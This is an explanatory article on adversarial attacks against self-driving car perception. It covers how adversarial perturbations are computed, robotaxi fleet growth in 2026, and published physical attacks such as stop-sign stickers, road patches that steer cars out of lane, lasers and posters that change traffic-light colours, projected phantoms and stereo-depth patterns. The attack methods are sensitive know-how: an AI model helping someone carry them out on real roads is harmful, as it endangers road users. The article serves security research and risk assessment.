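# Adversarial examples and the security of self-driving car perception

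## What is an adversarial example, and how can one reach a self-driving car?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. To a person, it usually still looks like an ordinary picture, sign or object. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in digital images. They matter for cars with automated functions because these cars use neural networks (models trained on many examples instead of programmed rule by rule) to recognize signs, pedestrians, lanes and other traffic. This recognition is part of perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its signs and its users.

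A self-driving car's perception system takes its inputs from public space, so anyone can change what a passing camera records by putting a sticker on a stop sign, without touching the car or its software. But a sticker that fools a neural network doesn't necessarily make the car drive through the junction, because several stages of processing lie between the network's output and the car's actions.

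### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its sensors first collect data about the scene. Most automated vehicles use some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records a flat colour image, so it is the natural sensor for reading signs, but it works poorly in low light. Lidar measures distance precisely by sending out infrared laser pulses and building a three-dimensional cloud of points from the echoes. Radar similarly sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure distance and speed. It works well in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution than lidar.

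In the next step, detection, a neural network called an object detector takes a single camera frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software ignores boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Tracking then links the boxes across frames into one object, so the software doesn't lose the sign if the detector misses it in a single frame. Planning chooses a path and speed that will stop the car at the stop line, and control turns the plan into braking and steering commands. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it. An error in detection can therefore affect tracking, planning and braking.

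A detector's error can also fail to change how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs altered by three published attacks. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors missed them in each stretch of the approach. Then they ran a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph and deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The strongest attack had a frame-by-frame success rate of 71.2%, but the car stopped at the line in every run.

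Part of the explanation is that the 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over the whole approach, and the detector, an older one called YOLO v2, did not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, was about 66%. The other part is where the misses occurred. The simulated car needed around 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. Between 20 and 15 metres, a newer detector under a different attack still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph covers those five metres in just over a third of a second, so even a camera that took only ten frames a second would capture at least three. If the misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be below one in a thousand.

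The car is still vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the way a sign grows in the image as the car approaches, the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70%. The study shows that model-level success (fooling the network in single frames) and system-level success (changing what the whole vehicle reports or does) need to be measured separately.

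### Who has to catch the mistake

A missed stop sign is less dangerous if a person is watching the road, and the level of automation determines whether a person must. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), by the roles of the human and the car. At levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance in the broad sense), the car steers, controls its speed, or does both, but the human remains the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a web guide to the SAE terms, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". In its public chart of the levels, SAE (2022) tells people to "constantly supervise" these features.

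From level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, which does all of the driving while it is on and within stated conditions. A person must take over when the system prompts them at level 3, but not at levels 4 and 5. A robotaxi is a ride-hailing vehicle run by an automated driving system, and usually has nobody at the wheel.

Perception attacks pose a particular problem at Level 3, where the human is a backup who takes over when the system requests it. A stop sign that the system has failed to detect wouldn't trigger a request. With driver assistance, the driver is responsible for catching errors but may not do so. The SAE definitions are based on the role that the design assigns, so a driver who neglects to watch the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

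### Many tiny changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make an image classifier fail with a change that people could hardly perceive. They found the change by turning the usual training procedure around. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and adjusts the model's internal weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and δ for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

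maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss and ε is the limit on how far any pixel may move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step approximation, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). This method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, then moves the pixel by ε in that direction.

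Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a crude model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change takes only 0.0002 off the score, but together the 10,000 changes take off 2. An image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the model no longer reports a stop sign. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, each pixel has moved by about five, too little for most people to notice.

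Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as far. So a model can work well despite rain, grain and dirt and still fail when someone makes a change of the same size designed to fool it.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Visible changes to the pixels raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though a person could still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they too behave largely linearly. That argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the path from a normal image to its adversarial version and found more non-linearity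 in that direction than in a random one. The sum above explains why a linear model fails and gives a good intuition for deep networks, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

Roadside attacks also tend to define a "small" change by the area it covers rather than by how much each pixel changes. A sticker that changed each pixel by only 2% would lose its effect when printed and photographed, so the attacker usually accepts a visible pattern and confines it to a small patch, where any colour is allowed.

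### Surviving the trip from printer to camera

In the digital experiments, the network receives exactly the pixel values that the attacker computed, but on a road it never does, because the printer shifts the colours, sun and shadow alter the brightness, the camera adds noise, and the sign's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches. Patterns from the standard methods often stop working under such changes, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that some researchers concluded that physical attacks were no threat.

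Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, undercut that conclusion with a method they called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising the pattern for one image, they optimised its average result over many simulated views:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x′ is the altered object, t is a randomly drawn view of it (with variations such as rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise or printing error), and E is the average over such views. The first term rewards patterns that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and λ sets the balance between the two. At each step the computer draws a fresh sample of views and makes an adjustment that helps on average across them. The finished pattern may not be the best for any single view, but it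 works across most of them.

The best-known object that Athalye and colleagues made was a 3D-printed turtle. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. They also found that a pattern generally has to change an object's appearance more if it must work across a wider range of views.

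Fooling a self-driving car with a sign is harder than fooling a classifier with a turtle. A classifier only names what is in a picture, while a detector searches the whole scene and decides whether there is an object at all, which makes it harder to fool, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) explains. The pattern also has to stay in one place and work in most frames of a video while everything else moves. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) report that earlier attacks on detectors worked from at most 12 metres away and 15 degrees off centre, and they extended the range to 25 metres and 60 degrees.

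### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Zhao and colleagues also used two terms that are still in use. A hiding attack makes the vehicle miss something that is there, such as a stop sign. An appearing attack makes it detect something that is not there, which will probably make the car brake unnecessarily. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

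Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings and can compute directly how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, adds a "gray-box" range in between, where the attacker knows, say, the model's architecture but not its weights. The main purpose of white-box tests, which may look unrealistic, is to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

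Manufacturers don't publish the networks in their cars, so an attacker who targets a car on the market will most likely need a transfer attack, which means designing the pattern on a different model and then using it against the car's. This can work because different networks that learn the same task often have similar weak points. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that a change computed for one network could fool another trained on different images. But the pattern may not transfer, and *Seeing isn't Believing* cites work in which physical examples made for classifiers failed against standard detectors.

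### Four ways to miss a stop sign

If an adversarial example makes a car drive past a stop sign, the car's sensors are still working properly. The camera records the sign accurately, including the attacker's sticker, but the network misreads it. In sensor spoofing, the attacker feeds the sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that imitate lidar echoes, so the data are wrong before they reach the network. The two attacks can overlap, because an attacker can design false signals that also make the network err.

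Breaking into a car's software or network differs from using an adversarial example because it doesn't require perception to make a mistake. An intruder who controls the car's computers could delete the sign from the list of detected objects or override the brakes. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. Engineers can stop such a break-in by repairing the faulty code, but they can't stop an adversarial example by repairing a single line, because it exploits what the network learned in training.

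When a detector misses a sign, there may have been no attacker, because detectors often miss unaltered signs. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2 missed an unaltered stop sign in more than two thirds of frames at 15 to 20 metres in sunny weather.

That last case is a matter of safety, which concerns harm from faults, bad luck and ordinary error. The other three are matters of security, which concerns harm that somebody intends. The injury at the junction may be identical, but developers need different evidence to show that each kind of harm is unlikely. Ordinary errors occur at some rate, so a developer can drive or simulate enough miles to estimate that rate and reduce it. An attacker chooses the input rather than drawing it at random from ordinary traffic. In the crude model with 10,000 pixels, tests with random noise would produce shifts of about 0.02, while anyone who knew the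 weights could produce a shift of 2. A good crash record is therefore strong evidence about how a fleet handles the roads it has driven, but only weak evidence about how it would handle a sign that somebody has prepared to fool it.

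## Why does perception security matter more as automated vehicles spread?

An attacker has to alter a road sign only once to affect every automated vehicle that passes it. More of these vehicles are on the road each month, and a growing number have nobody at the wheel. A successful attack therefore makes more cars fail, including more with no driver to correct the mistake, even though the neural networks are no easier to fool.

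### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The current count is better supported, because the city-by-city figures for September in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) add up to more than 3,600.

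California's regulator publishes ride counts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, up 50% from a year earlier.

Tesla's registered fleet in Texas has grown faster than Waymo's, from a much smaller base. When new state rules on automated vehicles took effect on 28 May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles on the state's register and Waymo had 577 (Bloomberg, *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's*, 2026). By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321 (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis, by 26 November (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

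Mileage is a better guide to how often a fleet would encounter an altered sign. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares the 558,000 driverless miles in Tesla's best week with Waymo's average of 3.90 million a week in the second quarter of 2026.

The latest results for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, also give distance rather than fleet size. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million automated kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). "Automated" is a wider category than "driverless" because it can include driving with a safety operator on board.

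Two other Chinese operators, Pony AI and WeRide, publish fleet sizes in their quarterly results (Pony AI, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026; WeRide, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). The figures for Amazon's Zoox (Quartz, 2026) and the truck company Aurora (The Alert Desk, *Waymo Leads Texas in Autonomous Vehicle Registrations*) are older and cover only Texas.

| Operator | Number | Date | What the number covers | Source |
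|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000 | October 2026 | Robotaxis, all cities | DiMauro |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | Robotaxis, with or without staff on board | Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | Robotaxis, with or without staff on board | WeRide |
| Tesla | 1,507 | 17 November 2026 | Texas register, including cars not yet in service | IT之家 |
| Zoox | 35 | May 2026 | Texas register | Quartz |
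| Aurora | 91 | May 2026 | Self-driving trucks on the Texas register | The Alert Desk |
| WeRide, consumer cars | over 100,000 | 30 September 2026 | Systems delivered at levels 2 and 3, with a driver at the wheel | WeRide |

Unlike the other rows, the last row counts systems for consumer cars. WeRide has supplied over 40 times as many of these as it has robotaxis, and it is only one supplier, so most vehicles that a roadside attack could reach still have a driver. The driverless group is far smaller, but it could grow five-fold at Waymo within 14 months.

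Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Pony.ai has a driverless light truck in production and is preparing its first deployments with logistics customers.

### More cars at every altered sign

Robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities. By Herger's figures, Waymo had over 1,200 cars working in the San Francisco area and over 900 in Los Angeles in September 2026. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or very roughly 170 miles per car per day. At that rate, the San Francisco cars would cover about 200,000 miles a day in a service area of some 330 square miles. Assuming 20 miles of street per square mile, though the true figure varies a lot between districts, a Waymo would pass an average point on those streets about 30 times a day. Waymos would pass a busy junction far more often, and a fleet five times as large in the same area would raise the average to 150.

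Attackers gain more from fooling perception systems as automated vehicles spread. A printed pattern costs the same whether it affects 30 cars or 150, and a service that provides 51,000 rides a day in one state is a more tempting target than a small one for anyone who wants to cause disruption. Having more of these cars on the road doesn't by itself make the average mile more dangerous. Five times as many cars produce five times as many failures at an altered sign, but they also drive five times as many miles, and the same is true of a pothole.

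Losing the driver matters more for adversarial examples than for most other hazards. Fog and darkness impair both people and cameras, but a person can usually read an adversarial stop sign. An attentive human driver is therefore a very good defence against such signs, and a robotaxi doesn't have one. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no passenger either.

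Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who help cars that get stuck. Waymo's staff helped at 161,824 stops in California in that quarter, or about one for every 200 miles driven. But a car that has missed a stop sign won't alert them, so remote staff are more useful against appearing attacks than against hiding attacks.

An appearing attack could also overload them. The California figure averages 73 stops an hour across the state. If a false obstacle at one busy junction stalled 1,000 cars a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, it would add about 42 requests an hour, more than half the usual load. Ten such obstacles would add about 417. Staffing must already allow for peaks, and an operator could send later cars around a junction once it understood the problem, so the extra requests would not necessarily overwhelm them.

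Remote operators' normal workload will probably grow with the fleet. Remote assistance held steady at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in the second and third quarters while mileage rose by 18%. Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo's expansion will require more remote operators as well as more cars.

### When every car runs the same software

A sign that fools one self-driving car will probably fool others with the same perception software under similar conditions. Human drivers don't share errors in this way, so one driver's mistake at a junction is a poor guide to what the next driver will do.

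To illustrate the effect on risk with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 automated vehicles pass an altered sign each day. There are 15 types of perception software on the market, and the sign fools exactly one, but nobody knows in advance which.

If the 15 types are equally common on this road, each accounts for about 67 of the vehicles. One type fails, so there are about 67 failures, for certain. If all 1,000 vehicles run a single type, there is a 1 in 15 chance that the sign fools that type and all 1,000 fail. Otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases:

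1,000 × 1/15 ≈ 67

The worst day has 15 times as many failures with a single type. That matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures, which seems likely. A city's tow trucks, ambulances and remote operators may handle 67 failures spread over a day but not 1,000.

The equality also depends on the attacker having only one try and no way to check it. Suppose the attacker can instead prepare several signs, test them, and keep the best. Against a single software type, the attacker would need 15 attempts on average to find a sign that fools every car. Against the mixed fleet, almost any sign fools some cars, but each fools only 67. Uniform software is then worse on average as well as in the worst case.

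How far the example applies depends on how different the 15 types are. If a transfer attack worked against all 15, variety would offer no protection. But tests on production cars have produced results closer to the example, finding adversarial road signs that reliably defeat one car model's sign recognition and fail against another's.

Counting car brands or models can overstate the variety of perception software on the road. WeRide's driver-assistance software went on sale in three models during 2026, so three seemingly unrelated cars may share a weakness. A single operator's fleet can also vary. In November, Waymo's Texas fleet consisted of 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 of its newer Ojai model, IT之家 reported. Their cameras probably view a sign from slightly different positions, which could defeat a pattern that works only in a narrow range of views. But the more perception software the two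 models share, the closer they come to being a single type.

### Shared fleets can recover faster

The main objection to this argument is that a robotaxi operator can collect reports from every car, notice that several failed in the same place, and change how all of them behave there. A thousand private drivers who each have an odd experience at the same junction may never tell one another.

Suppose the vehicles in the invented example pass evenly through the day and night, one every 86 seconds, and an operator notices a problem after ten failures and then needs an hour to act. If all the cars run the same type of software and the sign works, ten fail in 14 minutes and another 42 fail during the hour, for a total of 52 rather than 1,000. In the mixed fleet, a car of the vulnerable type passes only every 22 minutes, so its operator needs more than three and a half hours to see ten failures.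 About three more cars fail in the next hour, for a total of 13.

The single-type fleet now does better on average, since a 1 in 15 chance of 52 failures gives an expected 3.5, while the mixed fleet is certain to have 13. If the attacker has tested the sign in advance, the single-type fleet still does worse, with 52 failures to 13, but the gap has shrunk from fifteen-fold to four-fold. Fast recovery is therefore a strong objection to the scale argument, provided the operator can notice and respond that quickly.

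An attack that hides a stop sign from a car's perception system is hard to notice because the car's own log would show an ordinary junction with no stop sign. The operator would need another source of information, such as a stored map, the record of an earlier trip through the junction, or a complaint from someone who saw the car drive through. Attacks that create false obstacles are easier to spot because they make cars stop for no visible reason.

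How quickly an operator can respond depends on what needs to change. The operator could route cars around one junction within minutes, or send someone to take the sign down. Correcting the network takes longer because it requires finding new training data, retraining, and checking that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

Waymo's 2026 pause in freeway driving, which did not involve an attack, suggests how much a fleet-wide restriction can reduce service. The company stopped freeway driving for more than two months, resumed it at the end of July, and then restored access gradually. Its California rides fell from about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 a week in July and August, a dip that Hubbard notes coincided with the pause. Such a restriction protects passengers, but it would also serve the aims of an attacker who wanted to disrupt the service.

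Human drivers are easy to deceive too, and they also share weaknesses. Someone who steals a stop sign can fool almost every driver who doesn't know the junction, without any knowledge of machine learning. A robotaxi with a good map might do better, because it could stop where the sign used to be. A fair assessment of attacks on automated vehicles therefore compares them with the tricks that already work on people.

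Adversarial signs still add a less noticeable form of tampering to that list. Residents will notice a missing stop sign and report it, perhaps on the same day, but an altered sign that looks merely dirty or decorated could stay up for weeks because passersby can still read it easily.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove further. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this format. The count includes even minor contact, so the rate isn't comparable with human crash rates based on police reports or insurance claims, because people don't report every scrape.

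Pony AI says that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The lower premium suggests that insurers expect cheaper claims, though premiums also reflect repair costs, the terms of the policy and how the operator uses the car.

Smaller fleets provide less safety data. Tesla's robotaxis drove 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026. At Waymo's latest California collision rate, they would have had fewer than four collisions over that distance, too few to compare the two fleets with much confidence.

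Waymo doesn't have this problem, with 271.3 million driverless miles since 2020. But even that record is weak evidence about attacks, because a fleet's overall collision rate combines two kinds of mile:

overall rate = (1 − q) × r + q × h

A fleet's overall collision rate is qh + (1 − q)r, where q is the share of miles on which a car meets an object that someone has prepared to fool it, h is the collision rate on those miles, and r is the rate on all other miles. If q is close to zero, the overall rate is almost exactly r, whatever h is. A fleet that would crash at every altered sign could therefore have the same record as one that would never crash at any. Driving more miles on the same roads would make the estimate of r more precise but wouldn't help estimate h.

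A small amount of hostile activity could make h matter a great deal. Waymo's 6.0 collisions per million miles can serve as r. If a car met a prepared object on one mile in 100,000 and collided half the time (both numbers are again invented), attacks would add 5 collisions per million miles and nearly double the total. At Waymo's third-quarter mileage in California, that encounter rate would mean fewer than four encounters a day across the state.

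An operator also can't assume that q will stay constant. Attacks, unlike rain, might become more common as a fleet grows, since a larger fleet offers more to disrupt. To estimate h, testers have to deliberately expose the system to altered signs and false signals and measure how it responds.

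## Which attacks on vehicle cameras have been shown?

Researchers have been testing attacks on vehicle cameras since 2017. They have made camera systems misread signs, lane lines, traffic lights and distances, and overlook a full-size car. The headline success rates range from 30% to 100%, but they aren't comparable because some are the share of photographs that a neural network got wrong, and others are the share of simulated cars that left their lane.

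### Signs

In the best-known early attack, black and white stickers on a stop sign made a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the stickers with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, which they described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Like expectation over transformation, RP2 searches for one pattern that works across many views. They used real photographs of signs as well as computer-generated views, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also confined the pattern to areas shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

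They tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and one mostly on German signs. They photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The American classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and the German one, with its own set of stickers, labelled it "speed limit 80" in 12. Then they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera and checked every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames for the American classifier and 87.5% for the German one.

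Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" a score of 0.31. The attack was also white-box, and Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the attack's success rate at producing the chosen wrong answer fell to 70% and 60% for the two classifiers, though they still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases.

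A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, so later researchers attacked object detectors. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) designed altered signs to fool a detector called YOLO v5. Some designs hid a sign, some made a meaningless object look like one, and others made the detector confuse one sign with another. The researchers added blur and low resolution to the simulated views to imitate a shaking camera and a distant sign. Their outdoor tests produced more than 100,000 video frames, at distances of up to 30 metres and in sun, cloud and darkness. Range matters because a moving car gives a short-range attack little time to work. Jia and colleagues note that an attack from 2021 worked only within 5 metres, which gave it less than half a second.

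The researchers also drove a 2021 production car towards the altered signs, and its sign recognition failed both when they tried to hide a sign and when they tried to make the car misread one. This was a transfer attack, since they had no access to the car's software. But they tested only one car, and retests on several production models have given much less consistent results.

### Lane lines

In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, put white stickers on a stretch of road that had no lane lines. A Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system followed the stickers as if they marked a lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) that lane-centring systems are designed for roads with lane lines, so the test did not show how easily an attacker could mislead them on such roads.

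Sato and colleagues used a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair to attack lane detection on roads with lane markings. The patch leaves any lane lines it covers in place and uses only greys darker than the lines, so a person still sees the lane correctly. But the neural network wrongly detects a bend in the lane, and the car steers to follow it.

Fooling the network in one frame achieves almost nothing, because the car limits how quickly the steering can turn. At 45 mph, a single frame can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. Over many frames, though, the effect compounds. The steering angle keeps growing, a larger angle turns the car faster, and the further the car has turned, the faster it drifts out of its lane. If the steering angle grows steadily, the drift grows roughly with the cube of time. After 18 frames, or about 0.9 seconds, it could reach:

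18³ × 0.3 mm ≈ 1.75 metres

The patch has to keep working while the car veers off course, which changes what the camera sees. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict those later views and designed the patch to work across all of them.

The researchers tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives. They counted an attack as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.903 seconds or less on average. Even an attentive driver would usually react too late, which undermines the main safeguard in driver assistance, the driver's supervision.

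In simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. Sato and colleagues also tested a real car, injecting a trace of the attack into it instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, despite automatic emergency braking. These trials are good evidence of what happens once the lane detector has failed, but not of how reliably a printed patch would make it fail on a real road.

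To prepare the attack, the attacker also needs full knowledge of the lane-centring software and recordings of the target road from the same type of car as the victim's. Sato and colleagues assumed at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead of the victim, so heavy traffic might defeat the attack by covering the patch.

### Traffic lights

Hiding a traffic light is less useful to an attacker than hiding a stop sign, because a car whose stored map shows the light can slow down even if its cameras miss it. Making a red light look green is far more dangerous, so most attacks on traffic lights are designed to change the apparent colour.

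*Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates an attack on traffic light recognition that shines a laser into the car's camera. Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row rather than all at once. A laser pulse therefore leaves a coloured stripe across only the rows being recorded when it arrives. If the stripe falls on the traffic light, the software can mistake the laser's colour for the lamp's. The stripe has to be narrow, because a wide one makes the software less likely to detect the traffic light at all.

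Yan and colleagues tested a laser attack on two open-source recognition systems and five cameras, including one used on Tesla vehicles. Their best average success rate was 86.25% for making a green light appear red, but only 30% for the more dangerous change from red to green. The attack worked in consecutive frames against a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away. Its main limitation, as Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues note in *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), is that the attacker has to synchronise the laser with the camera and track the car as it moves.

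In 2024, Chen, Rampazzi and four colleagues avoided the tracking problem by aiming the laser at the traffic light, where the reflectors behind the lamps scatter it. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the attack worked from up to 25 metres away and reached success rates of up to 100% in indoor tests at low speed. Those tests covered only how the software classified the light's colour, not whether it would detect the light.

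Pavlitska and colleagues used printed posters rather than a laser. They designed the posters to hang under a traffic light and make a detector classify red as green. Their study is unusually informative because they tested the posters on a complete driving system, in a research car that drove itself around a closed test area. The system runs detectors on two camera streams and combines their results with earlier frames and a map.

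The posters were far less effective against this system than against a single neural network. In bright sunshine they never changed the reported colour. Under cloud they sometimes did, and the car then approached the red light without slowing down. Within about 7 metres, the system sometimes recovered the correct colour and then lost it again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres the system always reported red, but by then the car could no longer stop before the line and came to rest in the junction.

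At junctions with two relevant traffic lights, attacking only one didn't work, because the system's correct reading of the other overrode the error. Pavlitska and colleagues give no overall success rate for these drives. Their results suggest that a poster could make such a car run a red light, but only in the right weather, at the right junction, and if the attacker has white-box access to the detector.

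### Projected pictures

An attacker doesn't always need a specially designed pattern. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected ordinary pictures, which they called phantoms, in front of cars with driver assistance from Tesla and from Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based systems. These projections can make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there or adopt a false speed limit. The picture does look like a pedestrian, but the car wrongly treats it as a solid object.

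A phantom needs to appear only briefly. At 60 km/h, Mobileye's system reacted to images shown for about 125 milliseconds, according to *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, an article by the security company Kaspersky. A car travels about two metres in that time. Driver-assistance systems wait a moment before reacting so that dirt on the lens doesn't set off false alarms. A longer wait would filter out more phantoms but would also delay braking for real pedestrians.

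The 125 milliseconds is a reaction threshold and doesn't measure how often phantoms work. Projections are also faint in daylight, which probably limits the attack to the evening and night.

### Distances

A car could reject many phantoms by checking whether the supposed pedestrian has any depth, but attackers can also falsify the depth that cameras measure.

A stereo camera measures depth by comparing the images from two lenses placed side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, just as a finger held close to the face seems to jump when a person closes one eye and then the other. The distance is:

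z = f × B / d

Here z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses in metres, and d is the shift in pixels. The software finds d by taking a small patch of the left image and searching for it in the right image.

Identical stripes break this method because the patch now has several equally good matches. Take an invented camera for which f × B is 100. A car 10 metres ahead shifts by 10 pixels. If stripes on the back of the car repeat every 5 pixels, they also line up when the software tries a shift of 5 or 15 pixels:

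- 100 / 5 = 20 metres
- 100 / 10 = 10 metres (correct)
- 100 / 15 ≈ 6.7 metres

The image alone doesn't show which match is right, and no machine learning is involved. In practice the matches differ very slightly because of how the camera samples the scene into pixels and how the software calibrates the two images. These small differences can give a wrong match the best score.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to control how far away real obstacles appeared. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found similar weaknesses in another commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks that estimate depth, and a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

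The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a checkerboard-like pattern that researchers projected onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. The researchers also ran a driving test with a real vehicle, in which a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving framework.

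The braking test shows an appearing attack on a whole system. The opposite error, making a car seem 20 metres farther away than it is, could be more dangerous because the car behind might brake too late. But the 20-metre figure comes from a camera's depth readings, not from a crash or near miss.

Other results suggest that plain repetition doesn't fool every neural network. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a small repeating patch 7 metres from the camera, and a network called RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 metres. When they added regular gaps between the repeated elements, the estimate rose to as much as 14.1 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between different stereo networks. Conventional matching algorithms do seem vulnerable to repetition, because the ambiguity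 is built into the geometry. The effect on neural networks seems to depend on the network, the pattern and the size of the patch.

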